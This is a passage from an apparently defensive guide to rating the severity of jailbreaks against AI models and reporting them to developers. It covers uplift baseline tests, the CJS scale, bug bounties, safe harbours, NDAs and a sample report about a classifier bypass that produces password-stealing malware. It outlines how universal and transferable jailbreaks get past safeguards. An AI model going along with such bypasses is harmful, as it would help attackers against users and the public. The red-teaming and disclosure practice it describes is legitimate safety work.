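A model that stops refusing a harmful request may still not give useful help. It may answer a question about explosives with confident nonsense, or with a safety lecture that mentions a few chemicals. Counting every answer without a refusal as a success would exaggerate the danger, but a strict yes-or-no test can understate it. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) ran 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The yes-or-no success rate was 22.6%. The researchers considered this too low because it left out answers that gave part of the information, so they used a four-level scale instead.

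Testers with thousands of answers usually have other AI models grade them. *JADES* (2025) describes a system that splits a harmful question into smaller ones, checks whether the answer deals with each, and combines the results. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence had five models judge every apparently successful attack on Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models, and required at least four to agree. Using several judges catches errors made by only one of them, but models trained on much the same text may all make the same mistake about chemistry.

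For a serious finding, someone who knows the subject should read a sample of the model's answers. In cybersecurity, the expert can often also run the code against a private copy of the target, on a machine with no connection to anything else. An expert who reviews weapons instructions has to judge them by reading, and should see only as much as the judgement requires. Ideally, the sample also includes answers from other models, all unlabelled, so that the expert's opinion of the jailbroken model doesn't influence the grade.

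Errors in a model's output matter because an attacker has to sort through them. If a jailbroken model lists 200 suspected vulnerabilities and four are real, a skilled attacker may find the real ones, but a novice probably won't.

### The baseline test

A jailbreak can produce a correct, detailed and forbidden answer that is of little use to an attacker who could get it elsewhere. The baseline test measures how much the jailbreak adds, known as uplift, by giving the same task to other tools. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find a flaw in an open-source mail server. The tester writes down the task and what will count as success, then tries the task with weaker models, rival companies' models and ordinary tools such as a vulnerability scanner and a search engine. If a free model finds the flaw without a jailbreak, the jailbreak has added little. Anthropic ran this kind of test on Amazon's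 June 2026 finding with at least eight other models, and concluded that the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to Anthropic's strongest models.

Errors in the test can easily make the jailbreak look harmless. A tester who already knows where the flaw is may show the rival models only the relevant file. But finding that file among thousands may have been most of the work, and a weak model can often spot a mistake when someone points to it, so every model should start from the same material. A model trained after the flaw became public may also identify it only because it was in the training data.

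Other errors make the jailbreak look more dangerous than it is. A tester may spend a week on the prompts for one model and five minutes on the others. If a rival fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, whereas failing all of a hundred attempts would lower that limit to about 4%. Small samples also make rankings unreliable. If the jailbroken model succeeds in six of ten attempts and a rival in three, the gap may be due to chance, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if they had 60 and 30 successes in 100 attempts each.

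A model can also provide uplift by making a task faster or cheaper. An expert with a scanner might need three weeks to find the mail server's flaw, while the jailbroken model might find it in an hour. The baseline test should therefore record whether each tool succeeded, how much time and money it took, and how skilled its user was. If the only other tool that can do the task also needs a jailbreak, the report should include this, because an attacker may not have that jailbreak.

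### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so developers did not know which findings to deal with first and governments did not know when to act. It was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations access to its most capable model for defensive work. The early draft that followed, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), grades a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

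| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
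| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0 (none or "informational"). Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total places the finding in CJS-0, CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends. A publicly shared prompt that switches off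 safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 when it comes from common tutorials.

Graders may raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; it cannot be fixed soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

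The success rate matters mainly for ease of weaponization. A method that works 30% of the time needs a little over three attempts on average, which is near the easy end. But if that rate comes from only 3 successes in 10 tries, the true average could be anywhere from under 2 attempts to about 15, so the tester can't confidently place the method on this axis. With 30 successes in 100 tries, the range is about 2.5 to 5 attempts, and the score is much easier to defend.

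Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how capability gain depends on the date. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging library used by a vast number of Java programs, and it became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool is assumed to be able to, so capability gain and severity are both high. A technique that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total, but a grader could raise the severity level because the flaw was critical and the software was so widely used.

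In the other example, a present-day model does the same thing, finding Log4Shell after a jailbreak. The only difference is that every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. The jailbreak's breadth, ease and publicity don't affect this rating, because the grader never reaches those axes.

### Problems with the scale

A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding what to fix first. A developer that spends a month blocking something free tools already do wastes that time and probably annoys its customers. The baseline moves in ordinary security work too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

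But when several companies' models share a weakness, each company can use the baseline to dismiss it. If jailbroken models from two companies can both write the same attack, each company can score its own jailbreak zero because the other's model can do the same thing. Neither then has much reason to fix a flaw that attackers can use on both. One solution would be to count only what rival models do without a jailbreak, or with one that is already public. Another would be to grade the shared weakness once, against the tools that would remain if all the affected companies fixed it. The published description of the axes does not specify how to grade shared weaknesses.

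A falling baseline also makes an undated score misleading. The rule against lowering a score limits the grader's discretion within one assessment, but it evidently allows a later assessment to start again with better rival tools, as the Log4Shell example does. A report should therefore give the date of the baseline test and name the models used. Otherwise somebody could cite a CJS-0 from December as proof that a warning in June was mistaken, when both may have been right.

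Discoverability causes a different problem, because the score rises if the tester publishes. A jailbreak reported confidentially by a trusted tester scores zero, while the same jailbreak posted on social media gets the maximum. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since more people can use a published method. But using it to set priorities could reward testers for publishing, since a careful tester might get a slower response than one who posts the prompt, and less money if the bounty depends on severity. A confidential report also can't show that nobody else has the method. Other people may find the same behaviour independently, as the ChatGPT data leak in 2023 showed.

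Testers and developers can reduce this problem by recording two severity grades, one for the present and one that assumes the method becomes public. The second grade would be more useful for deciding how quickly to fix the flaw, since an embargo is temporary.

Another difficulty is that adding the scores could rank a jailbreak with a small capability gain above one that gives expert-level help, if the first is broad, easy to use and public while the second is narrow, hard to use and secret. Graders can correct this by raising a score, but only if they are willing to. The individual scores are more informative than the band, so a report should include them.

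The scale also leaves out where the model is deployed. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, points out that the same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. The developer may not know what its customers have connected to the model, so customers would have to judge this part themselves. The article predicts that most won't, because most never adjusted severity scores for software flaws to their own circumstances.

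### Software scores and other ways of grading

The obvious precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It measures damage to computer systems, so it works well for a leak such as EchoLeak, where an attacker reads private files, but poorly for a jailbreak. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* defines harm to integrity as an attacker changing a system's data without permission, or a user being able to deny having taken a critical action. A chatbot's explanation of how to make a nerve agent does not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so its CVSS base score would be 0 even if the explanation could lead to many deaths.

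Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10 because that score measures what the flaw does to an unpatched server. CJS measures what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and a model adds nothing by finding Log4Shell now. Someone who runs an old server needs the CVSS score, but CJS is the relevant one for deciding whether a chatbot's safeguards have failed badly.

People using a common scale can still disagree. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak CVSS scores almost two points apart. Severity alone is also a poor way to set priorities. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. Security teams now add other measures, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced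 federal repair rules based on CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC. A jailbreak scale could likewise take into account whether anyone is already using the method. Developers can check their logs for this, but testers generally can't.

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, sorts findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws instead of scoring them. To count as a security vulnerability, a finding must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give attackers meaningful uplift that could soon lead to concrete harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce puts traditional software vulnerabilities in this category, along with a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and those related to offensive cyber or biological capabilities. It treats nearly everything else as a behavioural flaw, including flattery,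 manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors.

The categories determine how Transluce discloses a finding. It generally tells developers about a security vulnerability before it tells the public, and it decides case by case whether to give them advance notice of a behavioural flaw. Behavioural flaws can be just as harmful. A chatbot that grooms children does serious damage without an attacker, and parents may be better off knowing immediately.

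Transluce's requirement for a feasible fix makes its approach quite different from CJS, which treats the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise the severity. Under a literal reading of Transluce's policy, a dangerous jailbreak with no feasible fix would not be a security vulnerability, so the developer might not get advance notice, though Transluce could still withhold the method from the public. A period of secrecy is less useful if nobody can use it to repair anything, but the developer could still restrict access or watch for misuse, so advance notice seems the better default for severe cases.

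CJS covers only cybersecurity, so it can only partly measure the severity of a universal jailbreak, which may work even in unrelated fields, as the US think tank CNAS (2026) points out. CJS rates a prompt that works on both malware and nerve agents no higher than one that works equally well on malware alone. For biology, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest drawing on an existing standard called BioTIER.

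*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, gives each jailbreak a more general score out of 10. It assigns up to 4 points for the number of companies and models affected, up to 3 for how widely the method can be used across subjects, and up to 3 for the danger of the output. For biological weapons, it has an automated test on anthrax that checks answers for signs of particular production stages and for numerical details. An answer that scores at least 70% qualifies for submission.

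0DIN's formula is public and quick to apply, so a tester can predict the result. But it has no baseline test, so a jailbreak that worked on every company's models and every subject would score 7 even if its output added no danger. CJS would score it zero. The anthrax test checks whether an answer contains the right kind of detail, not whether the detail is correct. An expert should still read the answer, because one full of wrong temperatures might pass.

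### Who does the grading

Developers usually grade reports about their own models. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, grades submissions at the company's "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers a jailbreak produces are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that such rubrics are often secret and differ between companies, so a finding that one company treats as top severity may hardly interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, yet the two write that developers contest the severity of even its findings.

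Developers have good reasons to be involved. They can see which model answered, whether other users have tried the same method, and how it got past the safeguards. Keeping the grading inside the company also limits how many people see dangerous output. Testers have their own interests, since a higher grade can mean more money and publicity, so neither side's grade should be treated as neutral.

CJS has a rule against lowering a score, but developers still have more discretion than that rule suggests. The developer chooses which rival models to include in the baseline and how much help to give them, and if it scores the capability gain as zero, the other axes no longer matter. An outside grader should check those baseline choices first. Because the developer has this discretion, a tester should also send it a proposed score for each axis, with the baseline results attached. A disagreement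 about one score is much easier to resolve than a general argument about whether a jailbreak is serious.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let testers appeal to an independent specialist. A developer could overrule the specialist only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published totals. This seems a workable compromise, because the developer keeps the final say but can't routinely undergrade reports without people noticing. Appeals would cost money and require specialists cleared to see dangerous material, so it may make sense to reserve them for findings that could be rated high or critical.

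There is also disagreement about who should own the scale. Resilient Cyber argues that it will be hard to build trust in a scale maintained by the companies it grades. It would prefer an outside body, ideally the security non-profit OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias, but the concern about ownership is sound regardless.

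So far, the industry has written the rating scales itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave endorsed CJS in August and urged other developers to join in and extend it beyond cybersecurity. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The large developers are more likely to all adopt a scale from the Forum than one from Anthropic alone. But the companies whose models it grades would still have written it, so independent appeals would be just as necessary.

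## Reporting to the developer

A tester who has confirmed a finding must report it to someone at the developer who can act on it. This is usually easy for a software flaw, because large developers have security teams and public reporting pages. Jailbreaks are often hard to report because most of those pages exclude them, and the few channels that accept them have very different rules about who may report and what they may say afterwards. A tester should read the rules before sending the first test prompt, since they also determine which tests the company permits.

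### Finding the right channel

Many companies put a text file called security.txt at a standard place on their websites. OpenAI's file lists a bounty page, an email address, a disclosure policy and a key for encrypting messages. Anthropic's lists a reporting form and a policy. These contacts lead to the security team, which is the right team for a leak of customers' files but may not deal with jailbreaks.

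The tester therefore has to decide what sort of flaw they have found before choosing a channel. As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered extracted training data only if it was sensitive and not public, and a leaked system prompt only if it contained sensitive information. A memorised medical record would have qualified, but a memorised novel belonged in a separate channel for copyright complaints. The rules also excluded harmful uses of a model that other tools already made possible, so a tester had to run something like the baseline test to show that the report was in scope.

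When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' products, it generally follows the recipient's own procedure. It prefers a security email address or a private report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it avoids public issue trackers, where anyone could read the details. These are good habits for any tester. OpenAI also generally stays out of other companies' bug bounties, so it is not bound by their terms, but an independent tester gives up more than OpenAI does by refusing the money.

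### Where developers accept jailbreaks

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Each company has several routes with different terms.

Anthropic's software bounty excludes jailbreaks and directs people to report them by email. Its invitation-only programme accepts universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, and Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of the model for testing. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form that anyone could use to submit the same kind of jailbreak. After the US government's action over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Participants do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal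 certain information.

OpenAI's security bounty covers ordinary software flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for dangers such as hidden instructions that let an attacker take over a user's AI assistant. This bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary contest for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

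| Channel | Jailbreaks in scope | Who may report | Payment for a jailbreak | Telling others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic software bounty | No | Anyone not under sanctions | None | Only after written confirmation, but testers may report similar flaws to other companies |
| Anthropic invited programme | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA, which also covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
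| Anthropic public form | Universal, biological | Anyone | None stated | No terms stated |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber, Fable 5 only | Anyone | None | Public after agreeing the timing, and other affected developers at any time |
| OpenAI security bounty | No | Anyone | None | Only after OpenAI's approval, which it aimed to give within 90 days under its July 2024 rules |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Only by exception | Anyone | Up to $7,500 | No terms in the launch announcement |
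| OpenAI biological programme | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA |

The $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news summary, so a tester should check it before relying on it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the invited programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That somewhat overstates the problem at Anthropic, which had the public form and also accepts jailbreaks by email. But Anthropic did not promise to reply to people who used the form, and its two email addresses are confusing. Its May 2026 software bounty rules list a model bounty address, while its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists a user safety address. A tester could write to both without including the prompt, then send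 the prompt to whichever replies.

Both companies' paid programmes ask for biological jailbreaks, so a method like Barton-Cooper's, which produced instructions for a chemical weapon, might not qualify for either one unless it also worked on their biology questions. The conditions are strict even for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full reward only for a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions, starting from an empty chat and without triggering moderation.

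OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This makes reports easier to check but excludes some practical attacks. An attacker can easily send ten emails, and an injection that works 20% of the time would probably succeed at least once. Testers also need many attempts when an injection's success rate is close to the threshold. If the true rate is 60%, a tester will measure a rate below half about 17% of the time with ten attempts, but less than 2% of the time with a hundred.

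Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google tells people to report them through the tools built into its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google does pay for reports of attacks on a model that have certain consequences, such as changing a victim's account or leaking private data. For other developers, such as Microsoft or China's DeepSeek, a tester should start with the company's security.txt file and ask whether the security team handles jailbreaks before sending one.

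In 2024 OpenAI justified excluding jailbreaks much as NVIDIA did, by arguing that model safety problems are not discrete bugs. But OpenAI now pays $50,000 for one particular jailbreak, so it evidently finds some individual reports useful. A more convincing reason to keep jailbreaks out of a public bounty is that thousands of people would submit trivial ones, such as prompts that make a chatbot swear.

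### Terms of service and computer crime law

The most likely penalty for breaking a developer's terms of use by testing its safeguards is losing the account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. A ban could do serious financial harm to someone whose business depends on the model, and an automated system might ban the account before anyone reads the report. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection". A company could interpret that to include the hundreds of automated attempts needed for a good estimate of how often an attack succeeds.

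Criminal prosecution is a more remote risk in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse access they already have. Someone with an ordinary account who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer has probably only misused their access. The risk is greater if a test retrieves another customer's files or sends hidden instructions to a stranger's assistant. It is also greater if the tester opens a new account after a ban, because the company has explicitly withdrawn its permission.

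In 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, defines such research as testing solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make products or their users safer. Selling a jailbreak to criminals or demanding money to keep it quiet would not qualify.

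The Justice Department's policy covers security research, so it may protect AI testers less well than software testers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Making a model leak a password is a test for a security flaw, but checking whether it encourages suicidal users to harm themselves may not be, and a jailbreak for weapons instructions could be argued either way. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has urged the department to extend the protection to AI research. Even if it did, the policy would not stop a company from suing or bind state prosecutors or other countries.

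### What a safe harbour covers

Because of these gaps, testers rely heavily on the companies' own promises. Anthropic promises in its software bounty rules not to take legal action over research that follows the rules, but it alone decides whether the tester acted in good faith, and it does not promise to leave the tester's account open. The rules also put jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone testing for them. OpenAI's July 2024 rules, by contrast, extended the safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though they excluded such findings from the bounty.

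Longpre and Appel recommend that a company not take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This protection is stronger than Anthropic's, because the company would need evidence before withdrawing its promise. HackerOne likewise recommends that a company not decide by itself what counts as good faith, and never withdraw a safe harbour retroactively.

In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to take no legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if someone else makes a claim over the authorised research. The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which addresses the main weakness of older ones. Companies have to opt in, however, even if they have already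 adopted HackerOne's separate safe harbour for traditional software. A tester can check for the AI safe harbour badge on the company's HackerOne page.

Adopting the AI safe harbour does not change which findings a programme accepts or pays for. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a tester reaches a model through a cloud host that has adopted the safe harbour, the host's promise may not bind the model's developer. No safe harbour can protect a tester from prosecutors or make it legal to possess material that the law bans outright.

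A tester should save a dated copy of the rules before starting, since Anthropic applies the version in force when the tester disclosed the flaw. If the rules don't mention research on jailbreaks, the tester may want to ask the company in writing whether its safe harbour covers that research. Testing an open-weight model on one's own computer avoids many of these problems, because the tester has no account to lose and doesn't access anyone else's machine, but the model's licence still applies.

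### The argument over confidentiality agreements

Developers have good reasons to want secrecy. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons is dangerous if it spreads, and an NDA gives the developer a legal remedy against a participant who leaks it. Participants in Anthropic's invited programme also receive the harmful questions it uses for testing and may learn how its classifiers work, which Anthropic could hardly share with people who were free to publish it.

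But the agreements cover much more than dangerous details. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, including one that no longer works. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 contest covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a participant could not describe how the company had responded. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, so it could publish its own account of a finding while the person who made it has to stay silent.

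Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that these agreements do more for companies' reputations than for public safety. They point out that a tester who signs may not be free to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw, or to tell a government. Some capable testers also refuse to sign. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would accept an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without payment. Testers who refuse may publish the jailbreak instead, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

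An ordinary embargo of a few months would not fully address the developers' concern, because a jailbreak prompt that the first company has blocked may still work on older models or on a rival's. This justifies keeping the prompt and the harmful answers secret, but not the flaw's existence, how serious it was or how long the repair took.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements under which testers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Testers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This seems clearly better than the current terms, and Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that a developer can accept something similar. That programme is a limited precedent because it pays nothing and covers one model, and because Anthropic opened it under pressure after the government had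 acted against Fable 5.

Submitting an existing jailbreak to an invited programme may bring it under the programme's NDA. Before joining, the tester should find out whether the NDA covers earlier work and whether it allows reports to other developers and to governments. The tester can ask the company this in writing. If the company will not allow such reports, the tester has to weigh the payment against leaving people unwarned.

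### What to put in the report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Each report includes the system, the times of the tests, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. It also includes tags to help the developer prioritise and, if the flaw is in a model's answers, the success rate. The paper calls for safe harbours, broader disclosure programmes and shared infrastructure to pass reports to every affected company.

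Anthropic asks for further details in its disclosure policy, including the likely impact, a suggested fix and any plans to publish. For a jailbreak, the result of the baseline test and a list of everyone who already knows the method would also be useful. Suppose a tester finds that an unusual way of formatting requests gets past the safeguards of Heron 3, a model from an invented company called Northfield. The report might contain these entries.

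| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | Heron 3, version of 14 September 2026, through the programming interface, at temperature 1, with no system prompt or connected tools |
| Time of tests | 26 to 29 October 2026, with the identifier of each request in the attached log |
| Description | A formatting method gets past the malware classifier, and the model starts to write a program that steals saved passwords |
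| Steps to reproduce | In a separate encrypted file, with the full prompt. Start a new conversation for each attempt |
| Policy violated | Northfield's ban on creating malware |
| Frequency | 34 successes in 100 attempts (95% confidence interval about 25% to 44%), with at least one success on eight of ten requests |
| Baseline test | Without a jailbreak, two rival models failed all 100 attempts each and a third succeeded in 4 |
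| Likely impact | Could help someone with little programming experience. A malware analyst read four answers and found them correct as far as they went |
| Suggested fix | Train the classifier on requests in this format |
| Tags | Jailbreak, cyber, malware |
| Who knows | The tester and the analyst. The analyst has not seen the prompt |
| Stored output | One encrypted copy of the shortened answers, for deletion by 1 March 2027 |
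| Publication plans | A general description without the prompt on 1 February 2027, 90 days after the report |

The success rate is especially useful to the engineer who tries to reproduce the flaw. If it is 34%, a single attempt will fail about two times in three, and a hurried engineer might then close the report. Five attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success, and twelve give more than 99%. The tester should include a recommended number of attempts in the steps to reproduce the flaw.

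The report should be short enough for a busy person to understand in a few minutes. Google told testers in its March 2025 rules that a link to a brief demonstration was more useful than a video explaining what might happen. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports on software flaws. OpenAI's reason is that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it.

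### Sending the report and recording the reply

An unencrypted email is a poor way to send a working jailbreak, because copies may remain on several mail servers and anyone with access to a shared inbox can read it. If the developer publishes an encryption key, as OpenAI does, the tester should use it. If the developer lists only an ordinary address, the tester can first describe the flaw in general terms and ask for a secure way to send the rest. The subject line should make the danger clear, for example "Universal jailbreak of Heron 3, malware, prompt available on request", because a vague message about "safety concerns" is likely to end up with general customer complaints.

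Some testers will not want to give their names, especially if they broke the terms of service to find the flaw. Longpre and Appel recommend reporting systems that let people submit anonymously and still answer the developer's questions. They note that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't allow this. A tester can email from a new account under a pseudonym, but the developer may still be able to identify them from the account that ran the prompts.

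The tester should state any publication date as a plan, not a threat. Anthropic and OpenAI both require disclosure to be unconditional, and a tester who writes "pay me or I will publish on 1 February" may lose the safe harbour and could face a charge of extortion. Giving a date is not in itself a threat, since Anthropic asks reporters to include their publication plans. But Anthropic also wants reporters to wait for its written agreement before publishing, so a tester who publishes on the planned date without it may lose legal protection.

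The tester should keep a log with the date of each message, who replied and what they promised, because tests and messages may matter months later if the two sides disagree. It also helps to record a cryptographic hash of the report, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer has the same hash, neither side can later claim that the report contained something different. The tester should also ask for a case number, and for credit if they want it. For software flaws that receive a CVE number, OpenAI credits reporters on request under a name or an alias.

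Anthropic promises to acknowledge software reports within three business days. OpenAI promised only a "prompt" first response in its July 2024 rules, and neither company mentions a response time when describing its biological programme. If the company has not promised a specific time, it is reasonable to wait a week before sending a reminder, or a day or two if people are in immediate danger. If the reminder also goes unanswered, the tester can try another address at the company or a personal contact. The next step is to contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can also take reports through FLARE-AI.

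### How developers have responded

Barton-Cooper says his October 2025 report to xAI drew only an automated reply. It is the clearest case of a report that seems to have led to no action, although he is campaigning for a better system and xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him. He and Gleave say that he sent screenshots, but not whether he included the prompt, which xAI would have needed to reproduce the flaw. If the prompt was missing, xAI should have asked for it, because the report was about instructions for a chemical weapon.

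Other evidence suggests that this was not just bad luck. Ahmed and colleagues told four developers about memorised books and recorded an acknowledgement from all of them except xAI. Grok was also still leaking users' chats two months after a researcher's warning in June 2026. These are only three cases, involving different kinds of flaw, but a tester with a serious finding about Grok would be wise to have a second way to report it ready.

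Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's built-in tools. They could mark an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and could not find out whether Google had acted. They also could not describe the method that produced the answer, which an engineer would need to know. Google warns on its form for reporting illegal content that submitting it does not guarantee any action. These tools may be adequate for reporting a single offensive answer, but not a universal jailbreak.

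Good contacts help a report get heard but don't ensure a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to reports from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. They also write that they have had to contact individual employees at the developers to get attention for some findings, which most independent testers cannot do.

Developers respond much better when they have asked for reports and set the rules in advance. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break through eight levels of safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000. The challenge shows that Anthropic can assess and pay for jailbreaks on a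 large scale, but not how it treats unsolicited reports.

Developers have an even better record of responding to reports of software flaws. By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in its AI products. DIGIT reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had rewarded 417 findings through its security bounty, with an average payment of about $591 over the previous three months. OpenAI has since raised its rewards sharply and now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional software flaw, more than three times as much as for a universal biological jailbreak. Microsoft repaired the Copilot leaks that Cato reported in 2026, though it took around three months.

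It is hard to say how typical these cases are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the NDAs prevent outsiders from learning how quickly developers respond, and people are more likely to write about a report that a company ignored than about one it handled well.

Developers may sometimes fail to reply because they have too many reports to handle. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how Google froze a bounty for open-source software amid a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. A public channel for jailbreaks would probably attract even more poor reports, since anyone can produce a screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving. Anthropic already reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports from AI tools and automated scanners, and it requires a working demonstration with every submission to its software bounty.

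## Flaws that affect several companies

When a developer fixes a flaw in its own model, the same flaw may remain elsewhere. The same jailbreak may work on a rival's model, a cloud provider may run the model with different safeguards, and people may keep using downloaded copies that nobody can update. A tester has to decide how many companies to warn, knowing that any of them could leak the method.

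### How one flaw reaches many products

Jailbreaks probably transfer between models because companies train their models on much the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues built strings of text that jailbroke open-weight models, and found that the same strings worked on several companies' closed chatbots, though much less often on some than on others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them combined basic public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but in only two of four leading models.

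A short trial can miss a jailbreak that transfers to a second model. If the jailbreak fails in 20 out of 20 attempts on that model, its true success rate there could still be as high as 17%.

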